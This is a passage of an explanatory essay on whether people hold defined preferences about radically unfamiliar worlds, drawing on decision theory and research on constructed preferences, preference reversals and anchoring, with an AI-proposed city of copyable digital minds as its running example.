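# Whether Human Preferences Are Defined over Radically Novel World States

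## What it means for a preference to be defined

A preference is a comparative judgement in which a person ranks one thing above another. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have mostly studied preferences among fairly ordinary things, such as foods, jobs, gambles and public policies. Preferences among whole worlds unlike any that has existed are a harder case. People may already hold such preferences without ever having voiced them, or they may hold none until they are asked and form them in answering.

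Suppose an AI system proposes a plan for a city where ageing has stopped and nobody needs to work. Most of the residents would be digital minds that could be copied. Digital minds are computer systems that have, or appear to have, mental capacities such as reasoning, feeling or agency. The system describes the city to a group of people and asks whether they want it, and most say yes. Their answers may reflect a ranking they held before they heard of the plan or one they formed while reading the description, and a tally of the answers would look the same in both cases.

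### Ranking goods and ranking worlds

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, separates four everyday meanings of "prefer". A person may enjoy one thing more than another, judge it to be better, favour it (as when a university gives some applicants a better chance of admission), or simply choose it, as when a waiter offers soup or salad. Nobody has lived in the example city, so there is no enjoyment to compare, and nobody has yet faced the choice. That leaves the judgement that one option is better. Hausman calls this judgement a total comparative evaluation when it ranks the options on every consideration the person thinks relevant. He argues that economists mostly do, and should, use the word in this sense. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) rejects both claims and holds that economics needs no explicit definition of preference. That dispute is about economics,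 however, whereas the people the AI system consults are asked which world would be better.

Some economists have tried to infer preferences from choices alone, without relying on judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the counterexample that people seem to have preferences among things they cannot choose between, such as the prizes in a lottery or different arrangements of Paradise.

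Economists commonly represent the objects of preference as bundles of goods, or lists of quantities. But whether someone would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants a fire, a shelter or a sculpture, so she is really ranking the results she can get with the goods. Most philosophers therefore take preferences to hold between propositions, or statements about how things are. The most detailed object of preference is a world state, a complete way the world could be.

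The difference is easy to miss because people normally rank a single good while holding everything else fixed. "I would rather not age" has a fairly clear meaning in a world of pensions, inheritance and jobs. In the example city, that background changes too. An end to ageing where nobody works and residents exist in multiple copies is a different outcome, and a person's liking for the single good does not automatically carry over to it.

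Richard Jeffrey, a decision theorist, gave the standard formula that connects the two levels. Each possible world *w* has a utility *u(w)*, a number that is higher for worlds the person prefers. The value of a proposition *X* is then the average utility of the worlds in which *X* is true, weighted by how probable the person thinks each of them is if *X* holds:

U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

"The city gets built" is a proposition of this kind. It is true in a vast number of worlds, including some where the copies live in peace and some where they do not, and its negation is also true in a vast number of worlds. A person who says she wants the city is ranking the first range of worlds above the second, but the question doesn't specify what happens if nobody builds it, so she has to fill that in herself.

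This presupposes that she can tell the worlds apart. In Leonard Savage's classic theory, outcomes ideally capture everything that ultimately matters. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, points out that real people's concepts fall short of this in two ways. They can be too coarse, so that two importantly different outcomes count as one, or they can omit some outcomes altogether. Dietrich also describes a "radical" form of unawareness, an inability in principle to imagine a thing, and presumes that it covers undiscovered phenomena and dimensions of reality that nobody has yet experienced. He holds that the objects of a preference should be things the person can conceive. If so, someone who cannot conceive some feature of the city can still have a preference about the city as she pictures it, but not about the city that people would actually build.

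Savage restricted his theory to what he called small worlds. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, he explained that you can always look before you leap in a small world, while a large world has some bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. A city of copyable minds seems to be a large world.

### Three umpires

How much we learn from a person's "yes" also depends on what a preference is. In *Anomalies*, Tversky and Thaler (1990) illustrate the possibilities with three baseball umpires, whose job is to rule on each pitch. The first says he calls them as he sees them, and the second says he calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic opens his review of the field, *The Construction of Preference*, with this passage.

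The first umpire treats values as facts, like body temperature, that people report as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second holds that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third holds that people commonly make their values during elicitation, which is any procedure that draws out a preference, such as a choice, a price, a rating or an interview. A constructed preference is one that someone forms during elicitation and that the way of asking helps to shape.

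The three views lead to different expectations about the example city. If values are like the multiplication table, one question is enough and rewording it will change nothing. If they are like temperature, a doubtful poll calls for better questions, which should make the answers converge. If the third umpire is right, careful questioning may also make the answers converge, but on whatever preferences the procedure tends to create. Convergence alone therefore cannot distinguish the temperature view from the third umpire's.

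Tversky and Thaler thought the research they reviewed most compatible with the third view, chiefly because people who choose one gamble will often put a higher price on the other. Slovic contrasts this with weighing, where a pan balance and a sliding scale rank two objects in the same order. He applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and environments. The example city is surely less familiar than any of these, which gives some reason to expect preferences about it to be even more constructed. But this is an extrapolation, and it does not cover every question about the city. A person may know directly that she wants no cruelty there but have no view about how many copies of a resident there should be.

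### Four tests

A preference is *defined* if a person's existing attitudes determine the same ranking under every fair way of asking. Nobody can inspect those attitudes directly, so the evidence has to come from whether people's answers change with the way they are asked.

**The same answer to equivalent questions.** Slovic describes two parts of rational choice theory's principle of invariance. Description invariance means that people's ranking does not depend on how the options are worded, and procedure invariance means that it does not depend on how they are asked. People violate procedure invariance if they choose the city over the present world but rate the present world higher when they score the two separately. Violations of description invariance are common even when the stakes are plain. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman described the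 same outcomes once as lives saved and once as lives lost, and the wording changed which programme most people favoured.

This test is harder to apply to strange worlds because someone must first decide which descriptions are equivalent. "A resident goes on living in a second body" and "a machine makes a replica of a resident" may describe one event. People disagree about whether they do, and a person who answers the two differently may be responding to a real difference.

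**Stability over time.** People are often unsure of their preferences and change them while making a decision, as Simon (2007) notes in summarising earlier work. If someone wants the city in March but not in June, and has learned and undergone nothing relevant in between, it is hard to say which answer her attitudes had settled. But a change of mind does not always mean that there was no preference to begin with. Children's favourite pastimes change as they grow up, yet their earlier preferences were real. A stable answer is not conclusive evidence of an existing preference either, since a person may form her view when she first hears the question and then remember it. Her answers in March and June would then match even if she had no preference before she was asked.

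Jeffrey's formula helps in judging whether a preference is stable under new true information, because it separates the probabilities of outcomes from their values, and either can change. Suppose a woman thinks the city could turn out in one of two ways. In the peaceful version, which she values at 10, the copies live quietly alongside everyone else. In the other, which she values at −20, whoever makes the most copies of himself controls every vote. The present world counts as 0. If she gives the peaceful version a probability of 0.8, the city is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and she says yes. She then learns that the plan sets no limit on copying. Her probability drops to 0.5 while her values stay the same, so the city is worth −5, and she says no.

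Her answer about the plan has reversed, but her ranking of the two versions and the present world has stayed the same. Her yes was fragile because it depended on a belief that changed when she learned the truth, but the underlying preference was defined all along. The test is more demanding when true information changes the utilities themselves. For instance, she might learn what it is like to share a childhood with forty other people and no longer assign the peaceful version a utility of 10. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences plus new information can explain a wide range of what looks like preference change. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more skeptical assessment, since formal models that trace every change to belief work only under fairly strong constraints.

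Coherence with a person's other preferences is usually taken to require transitivity, meaning that whoever prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* should prefer *x* to *z*. Suppose a man prefers the city to the present world, the present world to a city without copying, and a city without copying to the city. Each answer sounds like a preference, but together they rank every option below another, so they cannot guide a choice among the three. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared this to length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what anyone was measuring.

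Slovic defines complete preferences as those in which, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many theorists deny that rational preferences must be complete. Most of them require only that people could fill any gaps in their preferences without breaking the other rules, especially transitivity.

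None of these tests is decisive alone. A preference can be coherent even if someone made it up a minute ago, and a bad question can make her misreport one she has held for decades. There is good reason to consider a ranking defined if it passes all four tests, and the way a ranking fails often shows the source of the problem.

### Three things that definedness is not

How certain a person feels is a poor guide to whether her preference is defined. She can have a defined preference without knowing it. Sometimes what looks like a gap in her ranking can be filled in only one way, which she could discover by reflection, observation or inference. She may also answer a question immediately and with full confidence, but would have given the opposite answer if it had been worded differently.

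A defined preference is not necessarily right. An addict may have a stable, coherent and well-informed preference for smoking and also prefer not to have that preference. Followers of David Hume hold that a preference is open to rational criticism only if it is inconsistent or rests on false beliefs, while other philosophers think there are further grounds for criticism. Both sides can agree that a person may have a defined preference for a horrible world.

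Whether people agree is a separate question from whether each of them has a defined preference. If half of a group wants the city and half does not, each member may still have a firm ranking. If nine in ten say yes, they may share a value, or they may have answered alike only because they were all asked the same question. A poll that asks everybody one question once cannot distinguish these two explanations, however large the sample, because adding respondents does not vary the question.

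### Partly defined preferences

Whether a person's preferences are defined over strange worlds can depend on which worlds she is comparing. She may reject any world full of torture, however exotic the rest of it, but have no ranking of two pleasant strange worlds, such as a city whose residents merge their memories every evening and a city whose residents live for a thousand years and forget most of it. In the usual notation, where *A* ≽ *B* means that she considers *A* at least as good as *B*, neither *A* ≽ *B* nor *B* ≽ *A* holds for this pair. Her preferences between other worlds can still be well defined.

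Hausman's distinction between partial and total evaluations suggests why the gap falls where it does. A partial evaluation ranks options in one respect only. That is enough in the torture case, where nothing else about the world could make up for the torture, so she has nothing to weigh. One of the two pleasant cities offers closeness and the other offers length of life, so to rank them she must decide how much each counts. Robert Nozick held that reasons do not have preset weights, and that a person assigns the weights in the course of deciding. If he is right, her existing attitudes settle the cases that need no new weights and leave many of the others open. The gap might instead come from ignorance, vague words, or options that cannot be compared, and these need different treatment.

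Such gaps in a ranking are normal and often harmless. A person choosing one of five objects doesn't need to rank the other four if she knows which one she likes best. The gaps become a problem when someone else must act on the missing part of the ranking.

### Reporting a preference or creating one

Anyone who has to act on the group's approval of the example city is in that position. If the approval reflects a preference the group already had, the plan has met a standard that existed before it and that the AI system did not help set. If giving approval created the preference, the system helped write the standard as well as the plan, because it chose which features to mention, in what order, and what alternative to offer.

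Medicine has faced a version of this problem. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who argued that the usual rationale for having doctors inform and patients decide fails if informing patients and framing their options help to construct their preferences. On this view, doctors should help construct those preferences consciously and in a way that avoids domination.

Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic drew a more hopeful lesson from surveys that ask people to put a price on wetlands or clean air. Since people seldom have such prices ready, the three researchers wanted survey designers to work less like archaeologists, uncovering what is there, and more like architects, building something defensible. An approval built with that care could still deserve respect. But its authority would come from the quality of the process, and a process run entirely by the party that wants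 the approval would give it little authority.

A single answer is hard to interpret when preferences are only partially defined. People who turn the city down because its rules would let an owner torture copies are very probably reporting a preference they already have. When the same people pick between two harmless versions of the city, they may well be making up their minds for the first time. A yes to the whole plan combines both kinds of judgement, and the vote count does not separate them.

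## Preferences constructed when people are asked

Psychologists can test whether the way of asking shapes the answer by presenting the same options to the same people in two ways. They began with gambles, because gambles can be described exactly and played for real money. In 1968 Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people choosing between gambles relied mostly on the chances of winning and losing, while people pricing a gamble relied mostly on the sums at stake. This suggested a way to produce the pattern that impressed Tversky and Thaler, called a preference reversal, in which a person chooses one gamble but names a higher price for the other.

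### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found the predicted reversals among students. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the test with volunteers at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. One pair of bets from the casino looked like this:

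- The safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24.
- The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5.

On average, the safe bet wins 11 chips and loses 2, and the long shot wins about 13 and loses about 4, so both are worth 9 chips.

Each player first picked one bet from each pair and played it. Later the dealer showed the bets one at a time, and the player named the smallest number of chips for which she would sell each one. A roulette wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as her price, the dealer bought the bet for that amount, and otherwise she played it. Under this rule a player does best to name what the bet is worth to her, because a higher price could make her turn down an offer she would rather have taken, and a lower one could make her sell for too little.

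Slovic reports that players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

Suppose one of these players chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at 9 chips and the long shot at 15. If she stands by both her choice and her prices, the experimenter can sell her the long shot for 15 chips, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 9. She has then lost 6 chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that some people who persisted in this pattern would keep paying in this way.

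They found the pattern in all three of the 1971 experiments and in the casino, though its strength varied:

| Experiment | People | Method | Chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first | 173 | Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second | 66 | Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
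| 1971, third | 14 | Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |
| Las Vegas | 44 | Selling prices, real bets | 81% | 10% |

Each percentage in the last two columns is a share of the cases in which people had chosen that bet. If the reversals were only careless mistakes, the two columns should be more alike.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward for its other features, usually by too little. The price of the long shot therefore starts from 79 chips and that of the safe bet from 12. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The casino results for unfavourable bets also fit this account. Players seemed to start from the amount they could lose, and 76% of those who chose the long shot from an unfavourable pair priced the safe bet higher. A taste for holding on to bets cannot explain this,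 because it would have pushed the prices the other way.

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either. In the first 1971 experiment, people rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, on a scale from 1 to 4. When they chose the safe bet, their average rating was 3.10 if they later priced the long shot higher and 3.06 if they did not.

Many economists suspected that the experiments were at fault. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections, including that participants might have behaved oddly because psychologists ran the studies. They designed their own experiments to address these objections and, to their surprise, still found reversals. Later teams raised the stakes or put the money on a desk in front of the participants, with much the same result. Slovic reports that two teams eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repeated rounds, feedback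 and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

### Which answer is the real one

A reversal could arise because a person's preferences run in a circle, or because she answers differently when pricing bets than when choosing between them. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities by adding a sum of cash between a person's two prices, which could be 12 chips for the player above. Her prices imply that she would take the long shot over 12 chips and 12 chips over the safe bet. If she does both, and still chooses the safe bet over the long shot, her preferences run in a circle. If she takes the 12 chips over the long shot, she has priced the long shot above what she will accept for it in a direct choice.

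Only 10% of the reversals came from circular choices. In the other 90%, people's choices didn't match their prices, and nearly two-thirds of all the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone. So most people's choices were consistent with one another, and the inconsistency came from their prices.

Slovic warns against treating the choices as the real preference and the prices as a distortion of it, because choosing is biased too. In one study, respondents compared two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67% picked that programme. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would choose the programme that saved more lives, so it is not obvious which method, if either, is neutral. Tversky,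 Slovic and Shmuel Sattath, who ran the study, thought that people who choose look for a good reason and settle on the most important feature, while people who fill in a number have to trade lives against money.

In their casino report, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that the strain of combining different kinds of information can push people into shortcuts that misrepresent their underlying values. This assumes that people have such values and express them badly when they set prices. By 1995 Slovic had moved to the constructive view. The reversals show that the procedure helped to produce at least one of the two answers, but they don't settle which view is right. A person who already preferred the safe bet and merely priced it badly would have given the same pair of answers as a person who had no preference until she was asked.

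The answers also depend on how closely the options match the scale people answer on. When Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky replaced some of the money prizes with others, such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. They had predicted this because a dollar prize affects a dollar price more than a dinner does. Reversals also occur without risk. When participants were asked about $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one.

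Someone choosing between the example city and the present world may likewise go by the most striking feature, such as the end of ageing. If she scores each world separately, she may give more weight to features that match the scoring scale.

### Arbitrary numbers and orderly answers

Pricing and choosing are different tasks, so people may have reason to treat them differently. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) kept the task the same and varied an irrelevant number. In the study, 55 business students saw six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine, with an average shop price of about $70. The students each converted the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each item for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay for each item, knowing that either answer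 might lead to a real purchase.

Students whose digits were in the lowest fifth would pay an average of $16 for the keyboard, and those in the highest fifth would pay $56. The gap was similar for most of the other products. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The digits strongly affected how much students would pay but rarely changed which of two similar products they valued more.

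Ariely and his colleagues suggest that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices for a product rather than an exact figure. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and somewhere between $10 and $50 for a better one. If asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she could say yes or no. If she happens to say yes, she will keep her later answers consistent with that one. She will also say yes to the better wine at $25, and any prices she names will be at least $25, with the better wine higher. Her answers then seem to reflect a settled taste, though the first could easily have been different. Ariely and his colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness".

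In further experiments they replaced the products with an unpleasant noise played over headphones. People had no shop price to recall, and they heard a sample before naming a price, so they knew what they were agreeing to. In one, 90 students turned three digits of their social security numbers into an amount between $0 and $9.99 and said whether they would listen again for that amount. Those with higher numbers then asked for an average of $5.76 to hear the noise, compared with $3.55 for those with lower numbers. Both groups asked for more money when the noise lasted longer.

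The order of the questions also mattered. Some students priced 100 seconds of noise first, then 300, then 600, and the others priced them in reverse order. Both groups priced the 300 seconds second, but the first group asked for $5.56 and the second for $3.65. Each group had started from a moderate price and then adjusted it sensibly, up for longer noises or down for shorter ones.

Ariely and colleagues also tested whether a market would correct the effect. People in small groups bid against one another for payment to hear the noise, after an opening question that mentioned either 10 cents or a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids within each group moved closer together, but the groups that had started with a dollar stayed well above those that had started with 10 cents.

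Answers built on an arbitrary starting figure can therefore pass the test of coherence. But the students still seem to have had a fairly steady sense of how unpleasant the noise was, and no settled way to turn that into money. At the end of one experiment, they ranked the noise among ten everyday annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, and their social security numbers had no detectable effect on the ranking. By analogy, people might have a stable view on whether the example city is better than a city without copying, but no fixed view on how much privacy, say, they would give up to get it.

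### Weaker replications

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects of this size. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of the noise experiments, in which people first considered a payment of either 10 or 50 cents. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 29% more than those who had considered 10. This was roughly half the original effect and was not statistically significant (p = 0.253). Maniadis and his colleagues also urged caution about first findings in general, because the risk of a false positive depends on the size of the study, how plausible the idea was beforehand and how many researchers are studying it.

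Before the paper came out, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson disputed its conclusion in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013), a post on their blog, Data Colada. They measured the effect in standard deviations, a unit of how widely answers spread, and got 0.94 for the original and 0.26 for the replication. But the replication's margin of error extended up to 0.64, which would still be a sizable effect. Nearly half of its participants' prices were 10 cents or less, and an effect is hard to detect when prices are so close to zero and people round to the nearest nickel. Their objection is sound, but it shows only that the replication was inconclusive.

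*On the effect of anchoring on valuations* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a larger test. In Amsterdam, 316 people each rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. People who had rolled the highest fifth of prices asked for only 7% more than people who had rolled the lowest fifth. In the original study, valuations in the highest fifth were about two to three times those in the lowest, depending on the product. In the Amsterdam test, each extra euro on the dice raised the asking price by an estimated 2 cents or so, with a margin of error from minus 10 cents to plus 14.

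*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on all kinds of numerical judgement, puts the average effect of an anchor at about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect shrinks or disappears, however, when the anchor is a random number or when people have money at stake. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes earlier results on valuations as inconsistent and those from classic anchoring tasks as robust.

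Many people may respond to an anchor, then, partly because they take it as a hint about what a sensible answer would be. To that extent, they are learning something from the question, or think they are, rather than having their tastes shifted by noise. But a person who takes such a hint must have been unsure of her own figure. Surveys about future worlds are also closer to the conditions in which anchors work well, because the figures describing the example city would come from its planners, not from dice, and respondents would have no money at stake.

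### Things nobody has bought

Some of the sharpest disputes about constructed preferences have concerned *contingent valuation*, a survey method that puts a price on things like wetlands or clean air by asking people what they would pay for them in an imagined market.

Julie Irwin, Slovic and colleagues looked for reversals in such answers by asking people to compare an improvement in air quality with a computer upgrade. People tended to pick the cleaner air when choosing directly but to give the computer a higher cash value, and 41% of respondents reversed in this way. Slovic's explanation is that choosing makes people think of reasons, and the reasons for preferring clean air are nobler, while a better computer brings shop prices to mind.

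Critics of the method still cite a study from the early 1990s in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. On a simple reading, the respondents had no preference about the number of birds, and their answers expressed only their sympathy.

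Each person in the bird study saw only one death toll, whereas each person in the noise experiments priced several durations, and the prices rose with duration. People often find it hard to judge a quantity when they have nothing to compare it with. Ariely and colleagues cite a study by Christopher Hsee and others of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a drunk-driving conviction. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, and people who saw both side by side favoured the second. So the respondents who read about 2,000 birds may have cared how many died without being able to tell whether 2,000 was a lot.

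In 1993, a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reviewed contingent valuation for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. It concluded that careful surveys could give courts a reasonable starting point for assessing environmental damage. It recommended that surveys ask for a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost and that researchers show that answers vary with the size of the damage. The economist Jerry Hausman argued in 2012 that the method had not overcome its problems and that no number was better than one from such a survey. Richard Carson and other defenders answered that most well-designed studies find people willing to pay more for more of the good being valued.

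Both sides treat sensitivity to scale as the test, and it is a good test of whether people have understood the question and are answering with some care. But the prices in the noise experiments also rose with scale, while their general level depended on the digits of a social security number. A survey could therefore pass the panel's test and still produce values whose general level depended on the first cost it mentioned.

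People sometimes give opinions about things that do not exist. In a study reported in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the government should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, a law the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when the interviewer first asked whether they had thought about the issue. Nobody could have had a prior view about the act itself, so the opinions must have formed during the interview, though they may have drawn on existing attitudes, such as trust or distrust of the government.

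The example city differs from this kind of fiction because its description contains real features, which a person can have views about before she hears of the plan. Still, Bishop's study shows that some people will answer without a prior view. But most of his respondents declined to give an opinion, even though nobody had offered them the option. A survey about strange worlds that makes it easy to say "I have no view" would probably filter out some made-up answers.

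### Whether unfamiliarity makes it worse

If people construct more of their preferences when the options are strange, anchors and changes in procedure should affect their answers about strange options more than their answers about familiar ones. Few studies test this directly. Ioannidis and colleagues suggest that most of their participants knew roughly what a bottle of wine was worth to them, and that people may be easier to anchor on products they don't know. But they had also made it obvious that the anchor was random, and their experiment alone cannot show whether this or the participants' familiarity with wine explains the result.

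The original experiments do not support a simple link between familiarity and anchoring. For the shop products, students with social security numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others. For the noise, which had no market price, the gap was about 62%. Anchoring was no stronger for the unfamiliar item, although the two experiments differed in too many ways for a clean comparison. The effect persisted when participants heard the noise repeatedly. Seven of the 44 casino players worked as dealers in Las Vegas, and reversals were as common in the casino as among the students who named selling prices for imaginary bets.

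Practice alone therefore does not seem to steady people's answers. Reversals went away when people repeatedly made the same kind of decision, saw the results and paid for their inconsistencies. People get something like this when they buy groceries every week. But they can't get it for whole worlds, because nobody can live in the example city for a while, regret it and choose again.

Familiarity may matter more narrowly, by giving people standards for judging a quantity. Most people can tell whether a salary is high or a commute is long, but almost nobody has a sense of whether a life of a thousand years is too long. Evidence from separate and joint judgements suggests that answers about a feature like this will depend heavily on what the survey presents alongside it.

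## Preferences that exist before anyone asks

Charles Plott's own experiments had reproduced preference reversals, but in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) he proposed that people discover their preferences rather than make them up as they go. He called this the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) explains it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but her decisions do not always reveal them. When a task is new to her, biases can influence her decisions. With enough experience, and enough to gain from deciding well, she arrives at "considered choices" that reflect her stable underlying preferences.

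If Plott is right, people may have latent preferences about the example city, meaning preferences they have never expressed but that would emerge once they knew the city well. A person's first survey answers might be erratic, but with practice and better information her answers should get closer to a ranking she had all along.

### Testing the hypothesis

The hypothesis predicts that people will become more consistent as they practise for real money. Around 2000, Sugden, with Robin Cubitt, Graham Loomes and Chris Starmer, tested this by looking for violations of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. People often kept violating it after repeating the tasks for money, in some cases in a market. Practice does sometimes make people more consistent, as it did in the two markets that eliminated preference reversals.

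Steadier answers alone would not confirm the hypothesis, however. If practice uncovers a preference that was already there, people's answers should converge, whatever their first answers were. The groups in Ariely and colleagues' noise auctions did not converge, although nine rounds may have been too few to tell.

In a comment on Plott's paper, Daniel Kahneman objected more generally that Plott assumed people were rational whatever they did, and called their rationality latent whenever their behaviour did not show it. He compared this to a science of vision that explains only illusions and assumes accurate sight needs no explanation. People use blur as a cue to distance, which makes them overestimate distances in fog but helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. By the same reasoning, a consistent answer needs explaining as much as an inconsistent one, and a hidden preference is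 only one possible explanation.

Kahneman still thought that some of a person's answers could be truer than others. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman described an informal test in which people imagined losing either a theatre ticket or its price in cash, and said whether they would buy a new ticket. People who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then changed their answer to yes when they reached the lost cash. People who started with the lost cash said yes and stuck to it. Kahneman inferred that people saw the answer about cash as closer to what they really wanted.

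When Kahneman did the same with the choice between programmes described in lives saved or lives lost, people who saw that their answers conflicted were dumbfounded. Neither answer seemed truer to them, and he concluded that on some questions the "true self" has no answer. Sugden doubts that people think of themselves as having true selves as often, or as consistently, as Kahneman supposed. The observations are also informal. But the procedure could be useful for studying preferences about strange worlds. A woman might approve of the city when she reads that nobody dies of old age and disapprove when she reads that nobody ever makes way for the young. If she sees both answers together and rejects one, that is some evidence of an underlying preference. If she cannot say which one she means, there may be no underlying preference.

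### Wanting things that nobody has invented

The consumer researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that psychologists had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, partly because they design their experiments to produce the largest effects. He took his immediate liking for a pillow he came across in a shop as a sign that a preference can lie dormant until the right object turns up. He called such preferences inherent, meaning stable, long-lasting dispositions that exist even before anyone tests them. He thought that people can be receptive to features that do not exist yet, and that inherent preferences matter most when people actually experience a thing.

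In *The Synthesis of Preference*, a reply published with Simonson's article, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008) largely agree with him but prefer to speak of dispositions. Before Nintendo made the Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive remote control, nobody could have had a preference for that remote, but many people may already have had a taste for lifelike games. Kivetz and colleagues call general qualities of this kind, such as comfort, speed or pleasure, "meta-attributes". They think people's attitudes to these qualities are fairly stable, but that people use them to form preferences for particular products at the time of choice, in a way that depends more on the circumstances.

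They also point out that many of the effects psychologists cite as evidence of construction rely on preferences people already have. For instance, a shop can draw customers towards one of two products by adding a third that is plainly worse than it. This works only if the customers can tell that the third product is worse, so they must have some ranking to begin with. Kivetz and colleagues cite a formula by Tversky and Simonson that combines the two kinds of influence:

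V(x, S) = v(x) + θ · g(x, S)

Here *x* is an option and *S* is the set of options on offer. The value of *x* is the sum of *v(x)*, which is the same whatever else is on offer, and *g(x, S)*, which depends on the alternatives. θ sets how much the alternatives count.

Suppose *v* is 30 points higher for a city without cruelty than for one with it, and changing the alternatives can shift the comparison by at most 4 points. The person will then never choose the cruel city over the other, whatever else is on the list. If two harmless cities differ by only 2 points, the other options can change which one she chooses. This would explain why her answers about cruelty are steady while her answers about the harmless cities are not. But the formula assigns a *v(x)* to every option, so it cannot represent a person who has no such value for a strange world, which is the possibility in dispute.

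In a less friendly reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (2008) found the notion of an "inherent" preference unclear and argued that theories of construction already allow for stable preferences. For example, someone who works out her answer the same way each time will give the same answer each time. They added that construction can affect how much people enjoy an experience, as well as their predictions of whether they will enjoy it. Simonson relied on experience to bring out inherent preferences, but if the setting also affects enjoyment, liking a pillow on first touch is weaker evidence of a prior preference for it.

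Kivetz and colleagues accept that it is hard to test whether a given choice came from an inherent preference, since something in the shop that Simonson did not notice might have made the pillow attractive. They think the idea of inherent preferences is new enough to deserve some patience. Part of the dispute is also about what "constructed" means. According to *Values and preferences*, a review of this research, all preferences are constructed if the word means only that context affects them. Being constructed in this sense would hardly show that a person had no preference before she was asked.

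### From basic values to specific ones

Dispositions of this kind resemble what the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff calls basic values. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) hold that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values. Fischhoff described a range of views on how much people have worked out before they are asked a question. At one end is the view that people have articulated values, meaning they already know what they want on whatever specific question an interviewer might ask. At the other end is the view that they have only a few basic values, such as a dislike of cruelty or a wish for their children to do well, and must infer the rest when asked. Between these is the view that people have clear views on some matters and only partial ones on others.

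Fischhoff also held that people are more likely to have articulated values on a question if it matters to them, is discussed publicly, and is familiar. The example city meets the first two conditions fairly well, since most people care whether they will age and die, and writers have long argued about immortality and thinking machines. It is less familiar, because even someone who has read a good deal about long life has probably never considered it in a city of copyable minds where nobody works.

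The city does worse on the conditions that concern an option's consequences. People are more likely to have a preference already when the consequences are few, similar enough in kind to compare, familiar from experience and reasonably certain. The city would change families, property, politics and much else at once, and there is no obvious way to weigh extra centuries of life against the voting power of copies. Nobody has experienced these consequences, and even the planners would be guessing at how a population of copies behaves after fifty years.

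Finally, people know what they want more easily when they judge in a single role. Someone asked about the city has to answer as a possible resident, a voter and perhaps a parent. She may also wonder whether to answer for any copies of herself, who would have to live with the result.

These difficulties apply mainly to the plan as a whole. A person may still have an articulated value about one familiar part of it, such as a rule against torturing residents.

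### How experience steadies a preference

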